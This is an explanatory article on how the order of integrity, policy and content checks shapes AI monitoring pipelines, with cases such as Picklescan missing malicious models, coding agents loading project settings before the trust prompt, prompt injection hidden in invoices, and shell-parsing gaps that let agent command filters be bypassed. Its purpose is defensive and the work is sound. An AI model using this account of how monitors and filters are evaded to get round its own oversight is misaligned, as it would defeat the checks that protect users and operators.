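# How the order of checks affects the security, cost and reported performance of AI monitoring pipelines

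## What the checks in a monitoring pipeline do, and when their order matters

An AI monitoring pipeline is a series of checks on what an AI system reads, writes and does. For a chatbot, the checks mostly look for harmful questions and answers. An agent is a language model that can call tools to run commands, open files, fetch web pages or send email without a person carrying out each step. The checks on an agent also have to cover these actions, because a mistake can do damage such as wiping a database.

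By default, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, have to approve commands and file changes before they happen. They accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time some stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automatic checks take over part of this review. In some pipelines with several checks, the order of the checks affects only speed and cost, while in others it affects what gets through.

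An integrity check tests whether data, code or a record is complete, unaltered and from the stated source, for instance by comparing a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with a trusted value. A policy check tests whether a rule or approval permits a particular user or agent to take a particular action. A content check assesses what a text, image, file or command means or would do, usually using a classifier or a second language model.

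### One request, from input to log

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing checks around agents, defines eight points in an agent's run where a check can intervene. If an employee asks an office agent to add up the month's supplier invoices and email the total to the finance team, the request passes through all eight points.

The first point comes before the employee has typed anything. When the agent starts up, a check can examine its configuration and environment. An integrity check fits here, to establish whether the tool definitions and the rule file are the versions that the security team signed. The employee's message then arrives at the input point, where a policy check can establish whether this person may use this agent, and a content check can judge whether the message asks for something harmful. The next point comes immediately before the model call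 and covers everything the model is about to receive, including standing instructions and earlier conversation. Another comes after the model responds and before the surrounding software acts on the response.

The model responds by proposing to open the invoice folder. Before the tool runs, a policy check can compare the tool's name and parameters with what the agent may do. After it runs, another check can examine the result before it enters the model's context. Checking at this point matters for security because outsiders wrote the invoices, and one of them could contain text meant to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A content check can look for such text, while an integrity check can confirm that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since.

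The agent next proposes to send an email, so the checks at the pre-tool point run again. Microsoft's worked example is a rule that stops an email agent from writing to external recipients. The final answer then goes through an output check, and at shutdown the system evaluates the session for logging and audit. Integrity checks matter again here, since a log that anyone can edit afterwards is poor evidence of what happened.

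At each point the verdict is allow, warn, deny or escalate. If a check itself breaks down, the specification provides the option to fail closed, which means treating the breakdown as a refusal.

The order of checks depends on the point where a designer places each one, such as the input or the tool call, and on the sequence in which checks run when several share a point. In Microsoft's specification, the design determines some of this order, because the policy engine reads evidence supplied by classifiers and other services. A policy that depends on a classifier's result therefore has to wait for that result.

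### Gates and observers

A gate is a check that must finish before a request, answer or action goes ahead. An observer is a check that runs during or after it, so it can only stop the part that hasn't happened yet, issue a warning or record what happened.

A single setting often determines whether a check is a gate or an observer. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, an input guardrail can either make the main agent wait for it or run in parallel with the agent. OpenAI recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. A parallel guardrail is an observer. If it raises an alarm after two seconds, it can halt the run, but it cannot recall an email that the agent sent after one second. Human approval in the same kit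 is a gate, because the run pauses before the tool call, the application can store the run's state, and the run resumes once someone has approved or rejected the action. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers a similar choice between two responses to a detected risk, "annotate" and "annotate and block". Either is available for models, but only "annotate and block" is available for agents.

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with automatic decisions, uses both kinds of check. A classifier evaluates proposed actions before they execute and can block them. A separate probe scans what the tools return and, when a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, adds a warning before passing the result along. The probe finishes before the agent reads the text, but it is still an observer because the tool has already run and the probe cannot withhold the result. Anthropic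 applies the same split when one agent delegates work to another. The classifier can block the delegation, but it can only add a warning when the results come back.

### Combining verdicts and counting errors

A pipeline needs a rule for combining the verdicts of its checks into one decision. In a veto series, a request passes only if every check passes it. The checks in such a series are all gates, because a check that runs after the event can't block it. In an escalation cascade, a cheap check screens every request and sends only the ones it flags to a more expensive check, which decides whether they pass.

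These rules have opposite effects on errors. Adding a check to a veto series can catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Adding a second stage to a cascade releases harmless requests that the first stage flagged, but may also release some harmful ones.

Two rates measure a check's errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. For example, if 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a check blocks 16 of those and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its false negative rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, about three quarters of the blocks (49 of 65) are mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

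False positive and false negative rates have different denominators, so operators often measure them on different data. For the auto mode classifier, Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4%, based on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and a false negative rate of 17%, based on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure is much less precise because, with only 52 cases, one more miss would raise it by about two percentage points.

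### Five premises under which order cannot change the verdict

The order of the checks in a veto series cannot change the verdict if five premises hold, listed here with an example of how each can fail.

1. Every check receives the same input in the same form and answers consistently. This fails if a content filter reads an encoded message, finds nothing wrong, and the model then receives the decoded text.
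2. Neither the input nor the rules change before use. This fails if a reviewer approves a script and someone edits the file before the agent runs it, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.
3. The pipeline computes every verdict afresh for this request. This fails if a cache gives an employee an answer that the checks had cleared only for the employee's manager.
4. Every check runs unless an earlier one has already rejected the request. This fails if a rule lets file edits proceed at once, so that the content check never examines them.
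5. Running a check has no side effects. This fails if a rate limiter counts requests that the content check is about to reject, and the user's next, harmless request then finds the quota spent.

The proof has two steps. Let *x* be the request and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ the checks. By premise 1, each check receives the same input and gives the same verdict on it wherever it comes in the order. Premises 2, 3 and 5 rule out the other ways its position could affect its verdict: a change to the input or the rules, a verdict left over from another request, and interference from an earlier check. So each check gives the same verdict on *x*, pass or block, in every order.

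Whatever the order of the checks, *x* gets through exactly when all *n* verdicts are "pass". If all of them are "pass", every check runs and *x* gets through. If at least one is "block", every check before the first blocking one passes *x*, so by premise 4 that blocking check runs and stops *x*. By premise 2, *x* also stays the same after the last check, so the system acts on what the checks approved.

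The order then affects only cost, delay and which check gets credit for a block. If only one of three checks would block a request, running it first means the other two don't have to run. If two checks would both block it, whichever runs first gets the credit in the log.

Database researchers use the same logic to save money. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) describes queries in which a language model evaluates each condition on each row, such as whether a review is a complaint. Because AND and OR give the same result in any order, the order of evaluation affects a query's cost but not which rows qualify. The system therefore reorders the remaining conditions row by row, re-estimating after every model call how likely each condition is to hold. This is safe if the rows don't change during evaluation, but an agent's files, permissions and context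 may change while the checks run.

Language models may not judge "consistently", as premise 1 requires, because many of them sample their answers and can judge the same text differently on two occasions. If the checks' random variations are independent of each other, the chance that a request passes all of them is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ of each check's chance of passing it, so reordering the checks does not change the average result.

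The premises are sufficient but not necessary for a pipeline to return the same verdict in either order. A pipeline can violate one of them and still do so for nearly all its traffic, so a test on ordinary requests may miss the violation.

Premise 4 is probably the easiest to find failing in published documentation. OpenAI warns developers that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and it advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Microsoft describes a Foundry agent whose guardrail scans user input and final output for violence, but not tool calls or tool responses. Stricter settings on the underlying model do not help, because the agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's. Neither company presents this as a defect, and skipping checks can be sensible, but an operator's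 list of checks may include some that never ran on a given action.

Some designs try to make the order of checks irrelevant. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a protection layer for multi-agent systems, intercepts messages, tool calls and tool results before anyone receives or executes them, then runs the relevant checks on each event in parallel with one another. These checks are still gates, unlike OpenAI's parallel guardrails, which run in parallel with the agent itself. AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), combines separate judgments by applying the most restrictive verdict, and no other component can override a denial. Rules like these secure the second step of the proof, the combining of verdicts, but do less to secure the first. MAS-Guard still selects checks by eligibility rules that can exclude "trusted cases", so premise 4 depends on those rules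 being right. A strict rule for combining verdicts also offers no protection if the file changes afterwards.

*Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) gives an earlier answer to premise 5. It presents a language for writing security policies on Java programs, in which every policy has two kinds of methods. One kind examines a proposed action and returns a suggestion. The other updates the policy's records as the system follows the suggestions. Separating the two makes policies easier to combine. A rate limiter written this way could check whether the quota has room without using any of it, and count the request only once the combined verdict was known.

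### Ordering faults in MITRE's catalogue

Ordering problems in software predate language models. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring faults in software and hardware. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). One entry, MITRE's *CWE-696*, "Incorrect Behavior Order", covers products that perform several related behaviours in the wrong order, which may produce further weaknesses. The entry dates from September 2008, and some of the more specific entries beneath it date from a July 2006 draft.

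CWE-696 has seven direct children. Four concern checks, and one of those, early validation, has two children of its own:

- Early validation (MITRE's *CWE-179*): the program validates input before a protective step that modifies it, so dangerous input can arise after the check.
- Validate before canonicalize (MITRE's *CWE-180*): the program validates input before canonicalization, the conversion to the one standard form that the system will act on.
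- Validate before filter (MITRE's *CWE-181*): the program validates data before filtering it, and misses whatever becomes invalid through the filtering.
- Authorization before parsing and canonicalization (MITRE's *CWE-551*): a web server decides whether to permit a request before it has fully parsed the address.
- Early amplification (MITRE's *CWE-408*): the program allows a legitimate but expensive operation before it has authenticated or authorized whoever asked for it.
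- Access control check after access (MITRE's *CWE-1280*): a hardware component opens a protected asset before the check on it is complete.

The remaining three direct children concern the order in which hardware units start up.

Most of the six break premise 1, because the check examines one form of the input and the system uses another. Early amplification mainly affects cost. In the hardware entry, which Intel engineers submitted in 2020, the check is not a gate. MITRE's example is a circuit that updates a protected register one step before it updates the signal granting permission, and MITRE suggests swapping the two assignments. The catalogue's ordering family does not cover everything in the five premises. None of its seven child entries deals with cached verdicts or with rules that skip a check, and MITRE files TOCTOU flaws under race conditions instead.

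The entries show that engineers recognized and named these faults long before anyone put a language model behind a filter. They are weaker evidence of how common the faults are. MITRE lists the prevalence of CWE-696 as undetermined, and in its notes on validating before filtering it describes the category as "probably under-studied". MITRE expects programmers to introduce early-validation errors more often as secure programming spreads, because these errors usually come from badly implemented defences.

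## Verifying integrity before opening or trusting a file

Premise 5 is that running a check has no side effects. This is often false for files, because a program usually has to open a file to examine it, and opening it may run code stored in the file, change the program's settings, or trigger an error message that an attacker can learn from. An integrity check run afterwards is too late to prevent these effects. Cryptographers worked through this problem for encrypted messages about 25 years ago.

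### Encrypting and authenticating messages

A secure connection needs secrecy, which encryption provides, and integrity. For integrity, the sender uses a key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag for the message, called a message authentication code (MAC). The receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one sent. Someone who alters the message without knowing the key cannot produce a matching tag.

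The three most popular protocols of the time combined these steps in three different ways, which Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, set side by side:

| Protocol | What the sender does | What the receiver has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| SSL (web traffic) | Computes the tag from the message, then encrypts both together | Decrypt |
| IPSec (network traffic) | Encrypts the message, then computes the tag from the encrypted text | Verify the tag |
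| SSH (remote login) | Encrypts the message, and computes the tag from the unencrypted message | Decrypt |

A year earlier, in *Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare and Namprempre (2000) had compared the same three methods against several definitions of secrecy and integrity. They proved which methods always met each definition and gave counterexamples for the rest. They studied the combined scheme in isolation, whereas Krawczyk asked whether it protects a whole connection when the attacker controls the network. He showed that a protocol meant to work with any secure encryption method and any secure MAC must encrypt first and compute the tag from the ciphertext.

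Krawczyk's argument rests on a counterexample, an encryption method that keeps messages perfectly secret when used alone but encodes each message in an unusual way before encrypting it. The encoding means that some alterations to the encrypted text either change the message or leave it intact, depending on the message's content. An attacker can therefore alter the data in transit and learn part of the content, such as a password, from whether the receiver accepts it. The attack breaks secrecy even though the MAC works as designed. If the receiver verifies a tag on the encrypted text first, it rejects every alteration, so its reaction reveals nothing about the content.

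Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is safe with two common kinds of encryption, stream ciphers and a block method called CBC, but warned that seemingly harmless changes could break it. CBC later turned out to be vulnerable in practice to an attack by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, which Marlinspike (2011) describes in *The Cryptographic Doom Principle*. The attack exploits padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. An SSL receiver has to decrypt the message and examine the padding before it can verify the tag. Bad padding and a bad tag sometimes produced different errors, or the same error after a different delay, and an attacker who could tell them apart could recover the text byte by byte. Security proofs in this field traditionally assume that outsiders can't distinguish one decryption failure from another, but in these systems they could.

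Marlinspike's rule is that performing any cryptographic operation before verifying the MAC "will somehow inevitably lead to doom". *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)* (Gutmann, 2014) made this advice an internet standard, as an option for SSL's successor, TLS. The receiver must check the MAC before any further processing, such as decryption, and stop at once if the check fails. In one implementation, the new order required changing fewer than a dozen lines of code, plus about 50 lines to let the two sides agree to use it. Verifying first also prevents anyone without the key from exploiting any bugs in the code that decrypts, decompresses or parses messages, because their messages never reach that code.

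The advice has limits. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (2014), Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton argued that readers had applied the earlier proofs too broadly, because the results depend on the exact type of encryption. They examined 160 ways of combining a MAC with encryption that takes a starting value from outside, as standard methods do. Eight were always secure with good bounds, and some of the secure schemes they found resemble the supposedly inferior order. They also found that an international standard, ISO 19772, used the recommended order but was still easy to break because its MAC did not cover the starting value, which the receiver needs for decryption. An integrity check therefore has to come first and cover everything the receiver will use.

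### Picklescan and the malicious models on Hugging Face

People share AI models on Hugging Face, and many of these models are saved in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file executes these instructions, which can call arbitrary Python functions. To warn users about unsafe files, Hugging Face ran Picklescan, a tool that checks the instructions for blocklisted functions without executing them.

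The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but were not flagged as "unsafe". When loaded, the code would have connected to an outside server and given whoever ran that server control of the machine. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, dates the discovery to February and confirms the removal.

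Both files began with malicious code, and their instructions failed soon after it. To test what happens to such files, ReversingLabs made a valid and a broken version of a harmless file that writes a line of text to disk. Picklescan flagged the valid version, but on the broken one it stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. The loader also failed on the broken version, but only after writing the text to disk.

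The difference came from the order of operations. Picklescan validated the file first and scanned it for dangerous functions only if it was valid, so an invalid file skipped the scan. The loader executed each instruction as it read it, so everything before the fault still ran. In a veto series, failing validation would have blocked the file. Here it only skipped the content check, which also breaks premise 4. Hugging Face fixed Picklescan so that it detects threats in broken files too.

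This fault may not be what let the two models through. ReversingLabs thought the more likely reason was their unusual compression, which also prevented PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, from opening them with its default loading function. The company thought the models looked more like a trial of a technique than a finished attack. Its test showed that the ordering fault existed and that code could still run.

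A similar fault came to light later that year. Model archives contain checksums, which detect accidental damage. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, reports that a wrong checksum made Picklescan fail with an error, whereas PyTorch often skips the checksum and loads the model anyway. Because Picklescan verified integrity before content and nothing treated the failed check as a refusal, the file escaped detection. Picklescan's maintainers fixed this in version 0.0.31, on 2 September 2025. JFrog advises organizations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason.

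### How model scanning has changed

Hugging Face no longer depends on one scanner. Its *Third-party scanner* page describes the addition of JFrog's tool, which is designed to reduce false positives, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on Hugging Face. Users see the most severe label that any scanner assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The label is only a warning, so these scanners do not stop a user from downloading and loading a flagged model.

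Blocklists have also continued to miss malicious files. *PickleBall* (2025) reports malicious test files that a blocklist scanner classified as harmless. A second tool, which runs the file and watches its behaviour, recognized one of them, but only after the malicious call had executed. That may be acceptable in an isolated test environment, but not on a developer's machine. Picklescan's blocklist needed another fix in version 1.0.4, according to AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*.

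Another design removes the gap between scanning and loading by checking imports as the file loads. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a tool that hooks into Python's loader, compares each import with a list of permitted ones, and stops loading if an import is not on the list. Because the check runs during loading, a fault later in the file can't hide what came before it. The company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In its own benchmark, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the safe ones. The malicious files were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who study the list and design files around it.

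JFrog and Trail of Bits both recommend replacing pickle where possible with formats such as Safetensors, which do not let a file run arbitrary code when a program loads it.

### Signatures and attestations for model files

The trusted value in a hash check has to come from a safe place. If it is on the same website as the model file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how the file was made, such as the training data, code and software versions that went into it.

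Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that examines such evidence before a model, dataset or software package enters an organization's training or deployment systems. Each attestation contains the file's hash, so it applies to those exact bytes and nobody can transfer it to another file of the same name. They list the gate's work in this order:

1. Check the format and enforce safe loading, for instance by refusing pickle files.
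2. Verify signatures and provenance attestations, if there are any.
3. Scan the packages and the parts of the file that could run code, without executing them.
4. For high-risk files, optionally use evidence from running the file under observation, such as unexpected network connections.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records why.

Tan and colleagues propose checking a file's format before its signature, although a strict reading of "integrity first" would put signatures first. Their order makes sense because they do not assume that a trustworthy signature exists. In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code on loading. Without a signature, the team has to rely on the format rule and the scan for protection, and the gate quarantines the model for lack of evidence. This order is safe only if the format check can recognize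 a pickle file without loading it, because loading it would run the code that the gate is meant to stop.

No results support the design yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay at each stage, the number of files the gate can process, false positives on clean files, and the share of quarantine records that contain usable advice. They also plan to test coverage on compromised packages, malicious model files and backdoored models. They do not plan to compare different orders of the four steps.

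### Coding tools that loaded settings before asking about trust

Coding agents read settings from the project folder they work in. These settings can start programs, redirect the agent to another server or relax its permission rules, and a developer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's settings. The agents therefore ask whether the developer trusts the folder. This policy check on the source of the files must finish before the agent acts on them.

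In several versions of Claude Code, the trust check came too late. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes the most circular case. Claude Code determined its permission mode from settings files, including one inside the project, before it decided whether to show the trust question. A malicious project could therefore prevent the question from appearing by selecting a mode that bypasses permissions. Version 2.1.53 fixed the fault.

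NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an earlier flaw that could expose the user's API key, the credential that gives access to Anthropic's models. Claude Code read a project's settings and sent requests to the server named in them before it asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic changed this in version 2.0.65. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describe flaws that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it. Versions 1.0.111 and 1.0.39, respectively, fixed those.

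These four advisories appeared between October 2025 and March 2026. The problem may have recurred because the trust question has to come before every feature that reads project files at start-up, and a single feature that runs earlier is enough to make it ineffective.

Google's Gemini CLI had a related problem when it ran unattended, such as in an automated workflow reviewing outside contributors' code. With nobody to answer, the tool trusted the folder automatically and loaded its settings. Google's advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives the vulnerability the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News (2026), Novee Security, one of the companies that reported the vulnerability, described malicious settings running commands on the host machine before the agent's sandbox, which should have contained the damage, had started.

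Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI processes a folder's configuration files only after someone marks the folder as trusted, even in unattended runs. Workflows that relied on automatic trust no longer load their project settings until their owners update them. Owners can declare trust in advance with a single setting. Google tells those whose workflows handle outsiders' code to harden them first, because declaring trust without doing so brings back much of the old risk.

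Users may not give an informed answer even when a tool asks for approval at the right time. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports research by the security company Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four start helper programs that project files point to after showing a single dialog, which in most cases defaults to "yes".

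### Redacting logs before or after sealing them

A system can seal a log by computing a hash or signature over its records, so that later changes can be detected. If each record also includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can delete or reorder records in the middle without breaking the chain. But an agent's log may contain passwords and personal data that operators want to redact. What the seal proves depends on whether they redact the log before or after sealing it.

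If the system redacts a log before sealing it, the seal shows only that nobody has changed the redacted version. Suppose the office agent from the earlier example opens an invoice with hidden instructions to email the company's accounts to an outside address, and follows them. If a filter removes those instructions before the log is sealed, investigators will find an ordinary invoice followed by an unexplained email. The log will pass every integrity check even though the cause of the incident is missing. Investigators will also be unable to tell whether the filter worked properly or someone tampered with it to hide evidence.

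Sealing first and then redacting the only copy creates the opposite problem. The seal no longer matches, and a legitimate redaction looks the same as tampering. One solution is to keep the sealed original under restricted access and give most readers a redacted copy, which has its own seal and includes the original's hash. Another is to hash each field together with its own random value and seal the list of hashes. The operator can later delete a field and its random value but keep the hash, and the seal will still verify. Without the random value, someone could recover a short field such as a phone number by hashing every possibility.

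Some data, especially passwords, should never reach storage, even briefly, so redaction has to come first and some evidence is permanently lost. The sealed log can still record where the filter removed something, how much it removed, and which rule and version it applied. An investigator would at least know that the invoice had contained text the filter flagged as suspicious.

### Where "integrity first" stops helping

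A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. Whoever uploaded the two malicious models to Hugging Face could have given them valid signatures. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* therefore advises users to load models from people and organizations they trust, as well as to rely on signed commits. An organization needs a policy check to decide whose signatures it accepts.

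A trusted publisher can unknowingly sign a dangerous file. Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a model shows only in response to rare triggers. They add that scanning a model without running it cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. Signed scan reports have a similar weakness. A clean report from a version of Picklescan older than 0.0.31 would still have a valid signature, although that version could miss malicious files. Tan and colleagues want the report to include the scanner's version, which helps only if somebody compares it with the list of known faults.

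The order also matters less when opening a file has no side effects, as when a simple keyword filter reads plain text. Text that a language model reads is a harder case, because a prompt injection can influence the model's judgment of it. Verifying the source first keeps out text from unknown senders. But if an attacker takes over a supplier's systems, including its signing key, the invoices will arrive with valid signatures, and the content check will have to find the instructions hidden in them.

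## Checking content before or after it takes its final form

A content check can find instructions hidden in an invoice only if it examines the text that the model will read. Between an input's arrival and its use, software decodes attachments, extracts text from documents, shrinks images and fills in the variables in commands. If the check runs before one of these conversions, the system acts on a different form of the input from the one the check approved, which breaks premise 1.

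### File paths and web addresses

MITRE illustrates validation before canonicalization (CWE-180) with a short Java program that should return only paths inside a folder called `/safe_dir/`. The faulty version in MITRE's entry works like this:

1. The program receives the path `/safe_dir/../`.
2. It tests whether the path starts with `/safe_dir/`. It does, so the path passes.
3. It converts the path to canonical form. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path becomes `/`, the top of the file system.
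4. It returns `/`, which is outside the permitted folder.

The corrected version converts the path before testing it, so the test runs on `/` and rejects it. Both versions contain the same test and conversion, in a different order.

In validation before filtering (CWE-181), the program's own cleaning step creates the dangerous input after the check has run. MITRE's example is a script that rejects folder names with two dots in a row and then deletes every tilde, because tildes have a special meaning in other scripts. If a name has a tilde between two dots, deleting it puts the dots together, and the script doesn't test the name again. The script should delete the tildes first and then test the result. MITRE also advises decoding and canonicalizing before filtering, so the full order is decode, canonicalize, filter, validate.

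Authorization before parsing (CWE-551) is the same mistake in a policy check. In a web address, a single dot between slashes means "this folder", so adding one changes the text of the address but not where it leads. MITRE describes a server that looks for protected folders in the address before simplifying it. If the address contains an extra dot, the server finds no match and may serve the protected page. The mistake can therefore affect a list of what to protect, as here, as well as a list of what to permit, as in the Java program.

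MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Let *x* be the input as it arrives, *f* the conversion and *C* the check. The system acts on *f*(*x*), so it needs the verdict *C*(*f*(*x*)). A check that runs before the conversion computes *C*(*x*), which is certain to match only if the conversion never changes the verdict. If the system converts again after the check, it acts on *f*(*f*(*x*)), and the verdict on *f*(*x*) may not apply. The second conversion is harmless if *f* is idempotent, meaning that *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Converting text to lower case is idempotent, but decoding a web address is not, because the decoded result may itself contain something that looks like an encoding.

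Most reports of early validation concern file paths, but according to MITRE the concept "applies whenever validation occurs".

### Conversions in an AI pipeline

AI pipelines perform several conversions that can separate what a check examines from what the system uses.

| Conversion | What an earlier check sees | What the system acts on | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Encoded or compressed data | The decoded content | After the last decoding step |
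| Text normalization | Characters as the sender typed them | One standard version of each character | On the normalized text |
| Tokenization | The text, or the checking model's own tokens | The main model's tokens | On the final text, just before tokenization |
| Image resizing | The full-size image | The smaller image | On the smaller image |
| Document extraction | The file, or the page as a person sees it | The extracted text | On the extracted text |
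| Shell expansion | The command as the model wrote it | Programs and the arguments they receive | On the parsed command, and again on the expanded arguments |

Text normalization is necessary because Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, often has more than one way to write a character. The letter é can be a single character, or an e followed by a separate accent. A filter that compares characters treats the two as different, so the pipeline has to convert them to the same form before the check. Some kinds of normalization also change the meaning of the text. One common kind turns 10² into 102. The model therefore has to receive the normalized text too, or the check and the model will again have different versions.

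A language model receives text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. A classifier normally can't read the main model's tokens, because the two models usually divide text differently. The best available option is to finalize the text before it is tokenized and then give both models an identical copy. If the classifier accepts less text than the main model does, the pipeline also has to split long documents and check every part. Otherwise, the end of the document will reach the main model unchecked.

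The right place to check a document or image depends on who or what uses it. An employee who approves an invoice looks at the page, while an office agent may receive extracted text, including comments and other content that the page doesn't display. If the agent receives pictures of the pages instead, the check should run on those pictures after resizing. A service that also shows people the full-size image needs to check both versions.

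### Command filters and the shell

A shell, the program that interprets typed commands, removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and replaces wildcards with matching file names before it runs a command. A filter that checks the raw command may therefore check different text from what the program receives. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that 10 of the 11 popular open-source agents in a survey by Adversa AI failed to close this gap.

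*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured the gap in eight coding agents. Each agent parses a command, decides whether to allow it, and then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified checker and separately ran it in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container. Monitoring tools recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy.

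Li traced the violations to 17 causes. In seven of them, the checker's parser interpreted the command differently from Bash, which is the fault that MITRE's entries describe. When Li had two advanced language models operate the eight agents, all 16 combinations produced prohibited effects, although two of them involved an agent whose default settings permitted such commands. Li asked the models directly to run the test commands, so the trials show that the gaps exist in working products but do not measure how often an attacker could exploit them through, for example, a malicious document.

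Other violations occurred even though the checker and the shell parsed the command the same way. Many programs for inspecting files have options that write files or start other programs. A checker that recognizes the program's name but not the option will allow the command. Li tested 55 such cases, and the eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of them. Converting the command first would not have prevented these violations, because the checker already had the command in the right form but had no information about what it would do.

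### The case for "canonicalize, then check"

The argument for converting first depends on four claims:

- Harm comes from the form of the input that the system acts on.
- A verdict on one form may not hold for another.
- The pipeline can produce the final form before acting on it, without causing the harm that the check should prevent.
- Nothing changes the form again between the check and the action.

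If all four are true, the check should come after the conversion. MITRE's file path example is enough to establish the second. The claim about where harm comes from is usually true, but a malformed file can also damage the program that converts it.

Producing the final form safely is easy for a file path, because simplifying the path doesn't open the file. It is harder for a shell command, which can contain another command whose output becomes part of its text. The shell has to run the inner command to complete the outer one, so a checker has to approve the inner command before it runs, then check the outer command with the output filled in.

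Content can still change after the check if the pipeline passes on something other than what it checked. An agent has this fault if it canonicalizes a command by parsing it, checks the parsed version, and then sends the original text to a shell. Even MITRE's corrected program converts the path twice, once for the test and once for the value it returns. Returning the first result would remove any doubt that the tested and returned paths are the same.

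Li built a replacement called ShellPlan on this principle. It translates a command once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and starts the approved programs without sending any text to a shell. It checks arguments before the run and again after filling in variables and wildcards. It also has lists of permitted options for 20 common programs, and it refers anything else to the developer. An earlier prototype without these lists allowed 32 of the 55 commands with dangerous options.

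With the lists, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack cases under read-only rules. In a separate test with ten language models, attacks succeeded in none of 90 runs, compared with 62 of 90 without protection. Li designed both the defence and most of the tests. These results came after two rounds of auditing had found and fixed 14 security faults in earlier versions. A third audit still found a gap involving unusual folder structures when ShellPlan had permission to write files.

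ShellPlan has to imitate Bash and sometimes does so incorrectly. For one of the 434 commands it accepted from a public collection, it left out part of the output. An error like that can spoil the agent's work, but it doesn't let an unapproved program run, because ShellPlan still executes the plan it checked.

### Parsing input that nobody has checked

Converting first exposes the parser to input that no content check has approved. The previous section described model files that ran code when loaded and decryption steps that leaked information. Parsers for documents or commands can also have bugs. "Canonicalize, then check" therefore seems to conflict with the advice to verify integrity before processing anything.

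The conflict is smaller if the parser does very little. It can limit the size of the input, accept only a simple part of the language, and refuse or refer everything else. It must also not execute what it parses. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a command checker whose conversion step applies a fixed sequence of idempotent rules, decodes only to a limited depth and starts no other program. If a command then fails to parse and contains signs of high risk, the checker denies it. The stated aim is "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery".

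Commercial agents also limit what they try to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the script contains variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex applies its rules to the whole script. Claude Code splits compound commands and removes certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit on another command, before it compares them with the user's rules. Anthropic lists cases in which Claude Code asks for approval instead of treating a command as read-only, including when it can't fully parse the command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks about some commands with wildcards, in case a matching file name is interpreted as an option that deletes or writes something.

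Refusing complicated input creates extra work for users. In Li's tests on 161 harmless read-only commands, Codex's checker referred 37 to the developer and ShellPlan referred 12. Most of the other checkers referred fewer than 4%, but those tested under the same policy allowed between 12 and 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only. Codex allowed two of these, and ShellPlan allowed none.

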